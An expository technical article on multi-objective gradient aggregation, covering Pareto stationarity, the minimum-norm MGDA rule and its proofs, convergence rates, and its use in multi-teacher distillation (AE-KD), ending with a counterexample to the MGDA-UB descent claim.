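# Multi-objective gradient aggregation and the Agree to Disagree method for distillation from several teachers

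## Background: several losses, one network

Multi-objective gradient aggregation is a family of methods for training one neural network on several losses at once. A loss, which researchers in this area call an objective, is a number that measures how badly the network does a task. Training adjusts the network's parameters, often millions of them, to lower the loss. There is a standard way to compute the adjustment for a single loss, but when there are several, a change that lowers one may raise another, so the methods need a rule for choosing one adjustment for all of them.

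Training one network on several losses is common. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (Chen, Lin et al., 2025) surveys cases ranging from a vision system that labels the regions of a scene and estimates depth to language models that developers want to be both helpful and harmless. Another case is distillation from several teachers, in which a small network (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of several trained networks (the teachers), and each teacher contributes one loss. *Agree to Disagree* (Du, You et al., 2020) treats this as a multi-objective problem. Its method, adaptive ensemble knowledge distillation (AE-KD), uses an aggregation rule to set each teacher's weight.

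### What a small step does to a loss

Write θ for the parameters and L₁, …, L_M for the M objectives. The gradient of objective m, written gₘ, is the list of its partial derivatives. It has one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises when that parameter alone increases. Training proceeds in small steps of the form

θ ← θ − η d

where η is a small positive number, the step size, and d is a vector as long as θ. Ordinary gradient descent on one loss sets d equal to the gradient. With several objectives d is a combined gradient, normally a weighted sum of g₁, …, g_M.

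Taylor's theorem gives the effect of the step on each objective:

Lₘ(θ − η d) = Lₘ(θ) − η ⟨gₘ, d⟩ + a remainder that shrinks faster than η

The bracket ⟨gₘ, d⟩ is the inner product of the two vectors, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. It also equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Since the remainder shrinks faster than η, a small enough step lowers objective m if the inner product is positive and raises it if the inner product is negative. The course notes *Gradients* (2025) derive this from the definition of the derivative along a direction.

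In *Algorithms for unconstrained minimization*, Davenport and Romberg (2026) use the sign of the first-order change in the loss to test any direction of movement, whichever algorithm produced it. They add that a convex loss (bowl-shaped, without separate dips) never lies below its linear approximation, so if the first-order change is an increase, no step in that direction, short or long, lowers the loss. Neural network losses are not convex, and for them the test cannot determine whether a long step lowers the loss.

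### Conflict

Two gradients conflict when their inner product is negative, meaning the angle between them exceeds 90 degrees. A combined gradient d can also conflict with the gradient gₘ of some objective m, and this is the harmful kind of conflict. Quinton and Rey (2024), in *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization*, point out that a sufficiently small step along −d then makes objective m worse.

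Two gradients can conflict with each other even when their average conflicts with neither, so it helps to distinguish the two kinds of conflict. Suppose there are two parameters, with g₁ = (1, 2) and g₂ = (1, −1). These gradients conflict because their inner product is 1 − 2 = −1. A step of −0.01g₁ lowers L₁ by about 0.05 but raises L₂ by about 0.01. The average of the two gradients is d = (1, 0.5), whose inner products with g₁ and g₂ are 2 and 0.5. A step of −0.01d therefore lowers both losses, L₁ by about 0.02 and L₂ by about 0.005. A direction that lowers every objective to first order, as −d does here, is called a common descent direction.

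### Pareto optimal and Pareto stationary points

With several objectives, usually no single setting of the parameters is best. Sener and Koltun (2018) note in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* that two settings, each better on a different task, cannot be ranked without specifying how much each task matters. Dominance is a weaker comparison that does not require this information. One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. A setting is Pareto optimal if no other setting dominates it.

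Each setting of the parameters can be plotted as a point, with L₁ on the horizontal axis and L₂ on the vertical axis. These points fill a region, and those nearer the lower left corner are better. Where the region's lower-left edge slopes downward to the right, the points on it are Pareto optimal, because lowering L₁ means raising L₂. Points well inside the region are not Pareto optimal, because other points have lower values of both losses. Where the edge is exactly horizontal or vertical, its points are weakly Pareto optimal, meaning that no other point improves both losses, though one may improve without the other getting worse. On a horizontal stretch, for example, moving left lowers L₁ without changing L₂.

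A training algorithm cannot see this picture. It has only the gradients at the current point, and what it can check from them is whether the point is Pareto stationary, meaning that some weighted average of the gradients is zero:

λ₁g₁ + … + λ_M g_M = 0, with every λₘ ≥ 0 and the λₘ adding up to 1

For two objectives, this happens when the gradients point in exactly opposite directions or when one of them is zero. No common descent direction exists at such a point. *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* (Huang and Chen, 2026) derives this directly from the definition. If a direction d had a positive inner product with every gradient, the weighted average of those inner products would also be positive. But that average is the inner product of d with the zero vector, which is zero.

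Every Pareto optimal point is Pareto stationary, but a Pareto stationary point can be far from optimal for neural networks, because a gradient also vanishes at a local maximum. Convex losses rule out such maxima, but their Pareto stationary points can still fail to be Pareto optimal. For example, with L₁ = x² and L₂ = (y − 1)², the gradient of L₁ is zero at x = 0, y = 5. Putting all the weight on L₁ therefore satisfies the definition, and the point is Pareto stationary. It is not Pareto optimal, because moving y from 5 to 1 reduces L₂ from 16 to 0 without changing L₁.

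Hu, Ho and Yu (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization*, restate the classical result that a Pareto stationary point is weakly Pareto optimal if all objectives are convex, and Pareto optimal if all are strictly convex. Chen and colleagues show that Pareto optimality also follows if the objectives are convex and the weights λₘ are all positive. The example fails the second condition because L₂ has weight zero. Most convergence theorems in this field establish only stationarity, so for a deep network they guarantee only that training will approach a point where no small step improves every objective at once. Quinton and Rey call this "a rather weak guarantee", which seems fair.

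### Learning from a teacher's outputs

Distillation supplies objectives of a particular kind. A network that sorts images into K classes ends by producing K numbers, the logits, one per class, where a higher number means a more likely class. The softmax function turns logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

p[k] = exp(z_k / T) / (exp(z₁ / T) + … + exp(z_K / T))

T is the temperature, which is normally set to 1. A larger T gives a softer distribution that spreads the probability more evenly.

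Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* and explained why it softens the probabilities. The relative probabilities a trained network gives to wrong answers show how it generalises. For example, a picture of a BMW is unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but far less likely to be mistaken for a carrot. At T = 1 the small probabilities are so close to zero that they hardly affect training. If the logits for car, truck and carrot are 6, 3 and 0, the probabilities at T = 1 are about 95%, 4.7% and 0.2%. At T = 4, the temperature Du and colleagues use in their experiments on small images, they become about 59%, 28% and 13%, which are all large enough for the student to learn from.

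The student's loss is the cross-entropy between the two softened distributions. With pᵗ for the teacher's probabilities and pˢ for the student's, both at the same T,

H(pˢ, pᵗ) = − (pᵗ[1] log pˢ[1] + … + pᵗ[K] log pˢ[K])

For a fixed teacher this is smallest when pˢ equals pᵗ. Its gradient with respect to the student's logits has a very simple form:

(pˢ − pᵗ) / T

Each student logit therefore rises where the teacher's probability is higher than the student's and falls where it is lower. At high temperatures, the difference pˢ − pᵗ itself shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T, so the whole gradient shrinks roughly as 1/T². For this reason, Hinton and colleagues multiply the distillation loss by T² when they combine it with the ordinary loss on the correct labels. Otherwise, changing the temperature would also change the balance between the two losses.

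In one test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one trained alone made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's outputs at temperature T = 20, it made 74 errors.

### Several teachers

The teacher can be an ensemble, a set of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged. An ensemble nearly always outperforms any one of its members, but running all the models takes a lot of computation, so Hinton and colleagues wanted to compress the ensemble into one model. On a speech recognition task, an ensemble of ten models classified 61.1% of audio frames correctly, against 58.9% for a single model trained in the usual way. A student distilled from the ten reached 60.8%.

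There seem to be two ways to distil from M teachers p₁, …, p_M. One is to average their outputs and have the student match the average. The other is to compute a separate loss for each teacher and average the losses. Du and colleagues show in their Proposition 1 that these are the same thing. Writing Σₖ for a sum over classes and Σₘ for a sum over teachers,

H(pˢ, (1/M) Σₘ pₘ) = − Σₖ (1/M) Σₘ pₘ[k] log pˢ[k]

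= (1/M) Σₘ (− Σₖ pₘ[k] log pˢ[k]) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pˢ, pₘ)

The step works because cross-entropy is linear in the teacher's probabilities, which appear only as multipliers outside the logarithm. The same two lines of derivation hold if any fixed weights that add up to 1 replace 1/M, but they require averaging probabilities. The identity does not hold in general for the geometric mean of the teachers' predictions, which Hinton and colleagues also allow and which corresponds to averaging logits.

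This elementary result connects distillation to multi-objective gradient aggregation. As the right-hand side shows, matching an averaged output combines M objectives, each with its own gradient, even though it can be written with one target and one loss. The weights are fixed at 1/M regardless of those gradients.

### When one gradient decides the average

Equal weights do not give the objectives equal influence. Long vectors contribute more to an average than short ones, and Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, observe that a task whose gradient is much larger than the other's will dominate the average of the two. A little algebra gives the point at which this turns harmful. Let φ be the angle between two conflicting gradients, and let g₂ be the shorter. The plain average conflicts with g₂, and so raises L₂, exactly when

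length of g₂ < length of g₁ × |cos φ|

Thus neither conflict nor a difference in length is enough to cause trouble. Yu and colleagues agree that conflicting gradients do no harm on their own, since the average gradient still gives the right direction for lowering the average loss. They expect damage when conflict and unequal lengths occur together with high curvature, where the loss bends sharply along the step. The first-order formula then overestimates the gain on the dominating task and underestimates the harm to the other.

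When tasks have unrelated losses, the lengths of their gradients can be nearly arbitrary. For example, measuring one error in millimetres instead of metres makes its gradient a thousand times longer. In distillation, the teachers' gradients are more comparable because all the teachers share one kind of loss. By the formula above, a teacher's gradient at the student's logits has length |pˢ − pₘ| / T, which is at most √2 / T for a single image. Du and colleagues nonetheless give dominance as a reason for their method, writing that under plain averaging the most dominant teacher determines the direction and weakens the guidance of the rest. This can happen under the formula, because once the student closely matches most of its teachers, their gradients are nearly zero and the teacher it matches worst supplies most of the average. The length of that teacher's gradient doesn't show whether the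 teacher has information the others lack or is simply wrong.

One response is to choose better fixed weights and minimise the weighted sum, an approach called scalarization. Sener and Koltun object that finding good weights typically takes a heuristic or a search that uses a lot of compute. The alternative is to use an aggregation rule, or aggregator, which chooses how to combine the gradients at every step based on the gradients themselves. Quinton and Rey define an aggregator as a function that maps a matrix to one vector, the update d. Each row of the matrix is one objective's gradient at the current parameters. The simplest example is the plain average. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) instead takes the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the gradients, and AE-KD does the same with a cap on each teacher's weight.

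Rules like these return d as a weighted sum of the gradients, so choosing the update means choosing M weights. For every such rule that Quinton and Rey compare, the weights depend only on the inner products between pairs of gradients, including each gradient's product with itself. With ten teachers, the ten weights are computed from 55 inner products, however many parameters the student has.

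## The minimum-norm rule and why it lowers every loss

Suppose the losses L₁ and L₂ have conflicting gradients g₁ = (2, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1). Their plain average, (0.5, 0.5), has an inner product of 1 with g₁ and 0 with g₂, so a small step along minus the average lowers L₁ but doesn't change L₂ to first order. The vector d = (0.2, 0.6) has an inner product of 0.4 with each gradient, so a step of −0.01d lowers each loss by about 0.004.

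MGDA finds the shortest weighted average of the gradients. Less obviously, this vector also gives the step that most helps the objective that gains least.

### The best step for the objective that gains least

The objective that gains least is the one whose gradient has the smallest inner product with d. Fliege and Svaiter (2000), in *Steepest descent methods for multicriteria optimization*, make that inner product as large as possible. That aim has no solution on its own, because doubling d doubles every inner product. They therefore subtract half the squared length of d:

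maximise over d: min(⟨g₁, d⟩, …, ⟨g_M, d⟩) − ½|d|²

The penalty makes the expression strictly concave (dome-shaped), so exactly one d maximizes it. With a single objective, that d is the gradient, and the method reduces to ordinary gradient descent. With several objectives, d = 0 gives the value 0, so the maximum cannot be negative. If the maximum is positive, the maximizing d has a positive inner product with every gradient, so −d is a common descent direction.

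*A dynamic gradient approach to Pareto optimization with nonsmooth convex objective functions* (Attouch, Garrigos and Goudou, 2014) shows that the choice of half the squared length as the penalty affects only the length of d. The direction stays the same if the penalty is replaced with |d|ʳ/r, for any r above 1, or if it is dropped and only vectors of length 1 are allowed. In the example, the unit vector along d has an inner product of about 0.63 with each gradient, and every other unit vector has a smaller inner product with at least one of them. In this sense MGDA generalises steepest descent.

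### The shortest weighted average

The formula above contains no weights. They appear when a new variable t replaces the minimum, as Jiang (2026) sets out in *Auto-conditioned Gradient Descent Methods for Multiobjective Optimization*:

maximise t − ½|d|², subject to ⟨gₘ, d⟩ ≥ t for every m

At the maximum, t equals the smallest inner product, so the problem is the same as before. The standard way to handle the constraints is to give each one a multiplier λₘ ≥ 0 and add it to the expression, which produces the Lagrangian:

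t − ½|d|² + Σₘ λₘ(⟨gₘ, d⟩ − t)

Now hold the multipliers fixed and maximise over t and d. The variable t appears only in the product t(1 − Σₘ λₘ), which can grow without limit unless the multipliers add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives d = Σₘ λₘgₘ. Substituting this back leaves ½|Σₘ λₘgₘ|². The dual problem is to choose the multipliers that make this quantity smallest:

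minimise over λ: ½|λ₁g₁ + … + λ_M g_M|², with every λₘ ≥ 0 and the λₘ adding up to 1

The original problem maximizes a concave function under linear constraints, so strong duality holds. This means both problems have the same optimal value, and the best multipliers give the best d. MGDA's weights are therefore the multipliers of the constraints that require every objective to gain at least t.

Désidéri (2012) gave MGDA its minimum-norm form in *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization*. If the gradients are drawn as arrows from the origin, their weighted averages fill the convex hull of the arrow tips, which is a line segment for two gradients and normally a triangle for three. MGDA uses the point of the hull nearest to the origin.

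The dual is also much easier to solve because λ has one entry per objective, while d has one per parameter, possibly millions. *Barzilai-Borwein Descent Methods for Multiobjective Optimization Problems with Variable Trade-off Metrics* (2023) recommends the dual for this reason.

### The proof

Attouch and colleagues prove the main property of d by treating it as a projection of the origin onto the hull. Let d be the shortest vector in the hull and p any other vector in it. Every point d + s(p − d) with s between 0 and 1 lies on the segment from d to p, so it is also in the hull. Its squared length is

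|d + s(p − d)|² = |d|² + 2s⟨d, p − d⟩ + s²|p − d|²

If ⟨d, p − d⟩ were negative, then for a small enough s the middle term would outweigh the last one, and the point would be closer to the origin than d. That is impossible, since d is the shortest. Hence ⟨d, p⟩ ≥ |d|² for every p in the hull. The gradients themselves are in the hull, so

⟨gₘ, d⟩ ≥ |d|² for every m

For every objective with positive weight λₘ, ⟨gₘ, d⟩ equals |d|². Since d is the weighted average of the gradients, the weighted average of the differences ⟨gₘ, d⟩ − |d|² is ⟨d, d⟩ − |d|², which is zero. None of the differences is negative, so every difference with a positive weight must be zero.

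If d = 0, the point is Pareto stationary. Otherwise |d|² is positive, and a small enough step along −d lowers every loss. The losses with positive weight all fall at the same first-order rate, |d|². Those with weight zero fall at least as fast, even though their gradients don't contribute to d.

The inequality also confirms, without the duality theorem, that the two problems have the same solution. In Fliege and Svaiter's problem, the shortest vector d gives a value of at least |d|² − ½|d|², which is ½|d|². For any other vector v, the smallest inner product with a gradient cannot exceed the weighted average of the inner products, ⟨d, v⟩. The value at v is therefore at most

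⟨d, v⟩ − ½|v|² = ½|d|² − ½|v − d|²

This is less than ½|d|² unless v = d.

The result depends on reaching the minimum exactly or nearly. In *A two-stage search algorithm for constrained multi-gradient descent*, Lei, Gong and Yang (2025) cite Philip Wolfe's 1976 theorem that a vector x in the hull is the shortest one if and only if ⟨gₘ, x⟩ ≥ |x|² for every m. They warn that other vectors in the hull may raise a loss. In the running example, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give (0.8, 0.4), whose inner product with g₂ is −0.4, so a small step against this vector raises the second loss. Lei and colleagues consider limits on the parameters, but a limit on the weights, such as the cap in AE-KD, can also exclude the shortest vector.

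### Two objectives

For two objectives the weights have a closed form. Let α be the weight of g₁ and 1 − α the weight of g₂. The squared length of the weighted average is a quadratic in α:

|g₂ + α(g₁ − g₂)|² = |g₂|² − 2α⟨g₂ − g₁, g₂⟩ + α²|g₁ − g₂|²

Its minimum over all real numbers is at

α = ⟨g₂ − g₁, g₂⟩ / |g₁ − g₂|²

A weight must lie between 0 and 1, so MGDA replaces a value above 1 with 1 and a value below 0 with 0. (If the gradients are equal the denominator is zero, but then every α gives the same d.) For g₁ = (2, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1), the difference g₂ − g₁ is (−3, 1). The numerator is 3 + 1 = 4 and the denominator is 9 + 1 = 10, so α = 0.4. The combined gradient is

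d = 0.4 × (2, 0) + 0.6 × (−1, 1) = (0.2, 0.6)

Its squared length is 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.4, which equals both inner products, as the proof requires.

MGDA lowers both losses, but with the same small step size it lowers their sum more slowly than the plain average does. The inner products are 1 and 0 under the average, which add up to 1, while under MGDA they add up to only 0.8. The average still lowers the sum faster if both update vectors are first scaled to the same length. Whether MGDA's tradeoff is worthwhile depends on whether L₂ would have recovered later in training anyway, which we cannot determine from the gradients at a single point.

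Clipping happens only when the gradients broadly agree. The weight α is 1 exactly when ⟨g₁, g₂⟩ ≥ |g₁|², and 0 exactly when ⟨g₁, g₂⟩ ≥ |g₂|². Both conditions require a positive inner product unless a gradient is zero, so two non-zero gradients that conflict always receive positive weights. When clipping occurs, d is the shorter gradient alone. For example, if g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (3, 1), the formula gives α = 7/5, which is clipped to 1, so d = (1, 0). The inner products of d with g₁ and g₂ are 1 and 3, so objective 2 gains three times as much as objective 1 even though its weight is zero.

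Attouch and colleagues illustrate the unclipped case with a triangle whose corners are the origin and the tips of g₁ and g₂. The vector d is the perpendicular from the origin to the opposite side, and it divides the triangle into two right-angled ones. The angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, so the angle between d and each gradient must be less than 90 degrees.

### Where the rule came from

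Researchers arrived at this rule several times. According to Attouch and colleagues, Henry, Cornet and Smale studied the corresponding continuous motion in the 1970s as a model of how an economy might allocate resources. Cornet proved that the shortest vector gives the direction of unit length that maximizes the smallest gain among the objectives. Hu and colleagues credit Mukai's *Algorithms for multicriterion optimization* (1980) with an early form of the method and the theorem that Pareto optimal points are Pareto stationary. In 2000, Fliege and Svaiter introduced a steepest descent method that needs neither preset weights nor a ranking of the objectives.

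The name MGDA comes from engineering design. Désidéri introduced it in a 2009 report, *Multiple-Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA)*, as the cooperative phase of a longer procedure. In this phase, all criteria improve together until the design reaches the Pareto set. The designer can then stop or begin a competitive phase, in which the disciplines divide the design variables among themselves and play a game. Fiorini, Duvigneau and Désidéri (2014), in *Optimization of an Unsteady System Governed by PDEs using a Multi-Objective Descent Method*, applied a later version to a simulated system that changes over time. The usual approach minimises the cost averaged over time, but the cost can still be high at some times when the average is low. They treated the cost at each of several times as a separate objective, so that it would fall at all of them.

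### Solving for more than two objectives

Sener and Koltun brought MGDA to deep networks in 2018. Computational geometry already had solvers for finding the shortest vector in a convex hull, but they were designed for many points in two or three dimensions. Training a network on several losses produces only a few gradients, each with millions of entries. Sener and Koltun therefore used the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a general method for minimising a smooth convex function over a region with known corners.

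The solver begins by computing the M × M matrix G, whose entry in row i and column j is ⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩. After that it no longer needs the gradients, because the squared length of any weighted average is λᵀGλ, the sum of λᵢλⱼ⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩ over all pairs i and j. The steps are:

1. Start with equal weights, λₘ = 1/M.
2. Compute Gλ. Its entry m is ⟨gₘ, d⟩, where d is the current weighted average. Find the objective r with the smallest entry.
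3. Find the shortest vector on the segment between d and gᵣ, using the formula for two objectives. The fraction of the way to move is s = (|d|² − ⟨gᵣ, d⟩) / (|d|² − 2⟨gᵣ, d⟩ + |gᵣ|²), clipped to lie between 0 and 1.
4. Multiply all the weights by 1 − s, then add s to the weight of objective r.
5. Return to step 2, unless s is close to zero or the number of rounds has reached a limit.

Step 2 selects the objective that currently gains least because Frank-Wolfe minimizes a linear approximation of λᵀGλ, whose derivative is 2Gλ. A linear function over the allowed weights is smallest at a corner, where one objective has all the weight. Here, that objective is the one with the smallest entry of Gλ. Step 3 then moves towards that corner only as far as the true squared length keeps falling.

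With two objectives, the solver needs only one round. In the running example, equal weights give inner products of 1 and 0, so the solver selects objective 2. Here |d|² = 0.5 and |g₂|² = 2, so s = 0.5/2.5 = 0.2. The new weights are 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6, which is the exact solution.

With three objectives, convergence can be slower. Adding g₃ = (1, 2) to the example leaves the shortest vector at (0.2, 0.6), because that vector's inner product with g₃ is 1.4, which is above its squared norm of 0.4. So g₃ should end with no weight.

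| Round | Weights | d | Inner products with g₁, g₂, g₃ | Squared length of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | (0.67, 1.00) | 1.33, 0.33, 2.67 | 1.44 |
| 1 | 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | (0.00, 1.00) | 0.00, 1.00, 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.36, 0.48, 0.16 | (0.40, 0.80) | 0.80, 0.40, 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.29, 0.58, 0.13 | (0.12, 0.84) | 0.24, 0.72, 1.80 | 0.72 |
| Exact answer | 0.40, 0.60, 0.00 | (0.20, 0.60) | 0.40, 0.40, 1.40 | 0.40 |

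The solver alternates between objectives 1 and 2, and each round multiplies the weight of g₃ by 1 − s, so the weight approaches zero without reaching it. Stopping early need not matter, since the vectors after rounds 2 and 3 already lower all three losses, but the vector after round 1 does not lower the first loss. Wolfe's criterion can check progress without extra computation. At the solution, the smallest inner product equals |d|², and before then the difference between the two measures how far the solver is from the solution.

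Sener and Koltun found that the solver typically needs a modest number of rounds and hardly affects training time. Computing the gradients takes much longer. Each objective needs its own backward pass, the computation that produces a gradient, so training time grows roughly in proportion to the number of objectives unless one uses a shortcut, such as taking gradients at a shared layer.

### How fast training approaches a stationary point

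A rule that lowers every loss at each step could still make smaller and smaller progress and stop short of a stationary point. Hu and colleagues prove a theorem that rules this out for MGDA and many other methods. The theorem requires that, at every step, the combined gradient d is a weighted average of the gradients and does not conflict with any of them, meaning that its inner product with each is zero or positive.

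The theorem also assumes exact gradients, computed on all the data, and losses that are smooth and never negative. Let F be the sum of the losses. Smoothness means here that the gradient of F changes by at most S times the distance the parameters move, for some constant S. The proof is short. The gradient of F is the sum of the gₘ, so

⟨∇F, d⟩ = Σₘ ⟨gₘ, d⟩ ≥ Σₘ λₘ⟨gₘ, d⟩ = |d|²

The inequality holds because no inner product is negative and no weight exceeds 1. Smoothness limits the remainder in Taylor's formula, which gives

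F(θ − ηd) ≤ F(θ) − η|d|² + ½Sη²|d|²

With a step size of 1/S, each step therefore lowers F by at least |d|²/(2S). F cannot fall below zero, so the sum of |d|² over all the steps is at most 2S·F(θ₀), where θ₀ is the starting point. At least one of the first T steps must then satisfy

|d| ≤ √(2S·F(θ₀) / T)

The length of the shortest vector in the hull measures how far a point is from being Pareto stationary. It can't exceed |d|, so the same bound applies to it. For example, if F(θ₀) = 5 and S = 10, the bound is 10/√T, which is 0.1 after 10,000 steps and 0.01 after a million. This 1/√T rate is slow, but in general no better rate is possible even for a single loss.

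Fliege, Vaz and Vicente (2018) had already proved the same rate for MGDA in *Complexity of gradient descent for multiobjective optimization*. The newer theorem replaces separate proofs with two conditions that are easy to check. Because the argument treats each step separately, training can switch between non-conflicting rules and still converge. Hu and colleagues confirmed this on small test problems, choosing the rule at random or in rotation.

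The theorem guarantees that the sum of the losses falls, which is weaker than a fall in each one. For each loss to fall, the step must also be short enough. Suppose the gradient of every individual loss changes by at most K times the distance moved. Hu and colleagues show that no loss rises if

η ≤ min(⟨g₁, d⟩, …, ⟨g_M, d⟩) / (K|d|²)

For MGDA the smallest inner product is |d|², so the condition reduces to η ≤ 1/K, and one fixed step size works everywhere. Other non-conflicting rules don't guarantee this, because their smallest inner product can be close to zero while d is long. In the example, the plain average has a smallest inner product of zero, so no positive step size satisfies the condition.

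In practice K is unknown. Fliege and colleagues start with a step size of 1 and halve it until every loss has fallen by at least a set fraction of the decrease its gradient predicts. Each attempt evaluates all the losses again, and one sharply curved loss can force a tiny step on the rest. Jiang's method avoids the search by estimating K from the losses and gradients of earlier steps and keeping the largest estimate so far. If an early estimate is too low, a loss can rise, but Jiang proves this can happen only finitely many times. On several test problems the method needed fewer iterations and less computing time than a step-size search.

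### Which stationary point, and how good

These theorems don't determine which stationary point training approaches. For example, let L₁ be half the squared distance from θ to a = (0, 0), and L₂ half the squared distance from θ to b = (4, 0). The Pareto optimal points form the segment from a to b. At any θ, the gradients are θ − a and θ − b, and their shortest weighted average is the vector from the nearest point of the segment to θ. MGDA therefore moves straight towards that point.

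Training that starts at (1, 3) ends at (1, 0), with losses of 0.5 and 4.5, and training that starts at (3, 3) ends at (3, 0), with losses of 4.5 and 0.5. If training starts at (5, 3), which lies beyond b, clipping gives L₂ all the weight throughout, and training ends at b with losses of 8 and 0. The starting point alone determines the trade-off, whereas minimising the plain average of the two losses leads to (2, 0) from any start, with both losses equal to 2. Attouch and colleagues note more generally that, for convex losses, the trajectory ends not too far from where it starts.

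MGDA still involves weights. For convex losses, Fliege and colleagues show that if the parameters and weights converge, the parameters' limit is the minimum of a weighted sum whose weights are the limits of MGDA's own. They also show that the error after k steps is at most proportional to 1/k, measured on a weighted sum whose weights are the averages of those MGDA used in those steps. On the path from (1, 3), the weights are 0.75 and 0.25 at every step, and (1, 0) is the minimum of 0.75L₁ + 0.25L₂, so scalarization with those weights would have reached the same point. With scalarization, however, someone sets the weights according to how much each objective matters, whereas MGDA's weights follow from the starting point and the shape of the losses.

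The point where MGDA stops may also be a poor one. Since every gradient is in the hull, d is never longer than the shortest gradient, so it is zero whenever any gradient is zero. In the earlier example with L₁ = x² and L₂ = (y − 1)², MGDA therefore stops at x = 0, y = 5, although the plain average would keep lowering L₂ from there. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that MGDA may stall at suboptimal stationary points where other non-conflicting rules can continue.

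Their experiment on a census dataset suggests that this can matter in practice. They trained a small network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, with one loss for accuracy and two for fairness, and averaged the results over four runs. MGDA reached 75.7% accuracy, with gaps between groups of 61.0 and 7.6 percentage points on the two fairness measures. They also tested DualProj, which starts from the plain average and takes the nearest vector that conflicts with no gradient. With its weights rescaled to sum to 1, it reached 78.6% accuracy, with gaps of 53.7 and 6.6 points. Both rules brought the measure of Pareto stationarity close to zero, yet DualProj did better on accuracy and both fairness measures. Hu and colleagues did not design the test to rank methods. MGDA was also at a disadvantage, because it takes the shortest vector in the hull and so moves the parameters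 less from the same point at the same step size. Even so, MGDA's near-zero stationarity measure did not mean that its solution was as good as DualProj's.

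## Two shortcuts that weaken the guarantee

The proof that MGDA lowers every loss assumes that it uses each objective's gradient over all the shared parameters, computed on all the training data. Few people train deep networks that way because it takes too much computation. One shortcut takes the gradients at an inner layer, which saves most of the backward passes. Another computes them on a small random sample of the data. Both change the weights MGDA gives the objectives, so a step can raise a loss that the exact rule would have lowered.

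### Gradients at a shared layer

Many networks with several objectives have a shared encoder followed by a small separate head for each objective. The encoder maps the inputs to a representation Z, and each head maps Z to a prediction. The shared parameters θ are all in the encoder, so they affect the losses only through Z.

Write hₘ for the gradient of loss m with respect to Z, and J for the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the entries of Z (one per row) with respect to the parameters (one per column). The chain rule gives gₘ = Jᵀhₘ. Since J is the same for every objective, it comes out of any weighted sum:

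|Σₘ λₘgₘ|² = |Jᵀ Σₘ λₘhₘ|² ≤ ‖J‖² |Σₘ λₘhₘ|²

Here ‖J‖ is the largest factor by which Jᵀ can stretch a vector. MGDA minimises the left-hand side, while Sener and Koltun minimise the right-hand side, dropping ‖J‖² because it doesn't depend on the weights. This gives the minimum-norm rule applied to the layer gradients hₘ, which they call MGDA-UB, for "upper bound". AE-KD takes a similar shortcut, using the student's logits as the shared layer.

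The exact rule requires every gₘ separately, which takes M backward passes through the encoder. MGDA-UB chooses the weights using only the hₘ, which are computed by backpropagating through the heads to Z. It then backpropagates the single vector Σₘ λₘhₘ through the encoder, which gives Jᵀ Σₘ λₘhₘ = Σₘ λₘgₘ exactly. The encoder therefore needs only one backward pass, however many objectives there are, and only the choice of weights is approximate.

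MGDA-UB greatly reduced training time in Sener and Koltun's 2018 tests. On CelebA, a set of 200,000 face photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes, each treated as a task, training on one graphics card took 429.9 hours with the exact rule and 16.1 hours with MGDA-UB. With three tasks on street scenes, the time fell from 38.6 to 23.3 hours. Accuracy did not fall. The average error on CelebA was 8.33% with the exact rule and 8.25% with MGDA-UB, which also did slightly better on all three street-scene measures. Sener and Koltun hypothesize that noise disturbs the weights less when the gradients have thousands of entries rather than millions.

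### Why a full-rank Jacobian is not enough

Sener and Koltun also claim that the shortcut keeps MGDA's guarantee. In Theorem 1, they assume that J has full rank, meaning here that Jᵀ maps no non-zero vector to zero. They conclude that either the current point is Pareto stationary or the MGDA-UB update lowers every loss.

The stationarity claim is correct. If Σₘ λₘhₘ is zero, so is Σₘ λₘgₘ, and full rank gives the converse. MGDA-UB therefore stops at exactly the points where MGDA stops. The descent claim is false, and a counterexample needs only two shared parameters.

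Let the layer compute z₁ = θ₁ and z₂ = 3θ₂. Its Jacobian is diagonal with entries 1 and 3, which has full rank. Let the layer gradients be h₁ = (3, −1) and h₂ = (−1, 3). They have equal lengths, so MGDA-UB gives each a weight of 0.5. The chain rule multiplies the second entry of each by 3, so the parameter gradients are g₁ = (3, −3) and g₂ = (−1, 9), and the update is

d = 0.5 × (3, −3) + 0.5 × (−1, 9) = (1, 3)

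The inner product of d with g₂ is 26, but with g₁ it is 3 − 9 = −6. A step of −0.01d therefore lowers L₂ by about 0.26 and raises L₁ by about 0.06. The exact rule gives g₁ and g₂ weights of 0.7 and 0.3, so d = (1.8, 0.6). Both inner products are then 3.6, so a small step along −d lowers both losses.

The error is in one step of the proof in the supplement. With u = Σₘ λₘhₘ, the inner product of the update with gₘ is uᵀJJᵀhₘ, which must be non-negative for the theorem to hold. Sener and Koltun note that JJᵀ is positive definite and conclude that it is enough to show uᵀhₘ ≥ 0, which the minimum-norm rule does guarantee at the layer. But positive definiteness only ensures that vᵀJJᵀv is positive, with the same vector on both sides, so uᵀJJᵀhₘ can be negative even when uᵀhₘ is positive. In the example, uᵀh₁ is 2 and uᵀJJᵀh₁ is −6.

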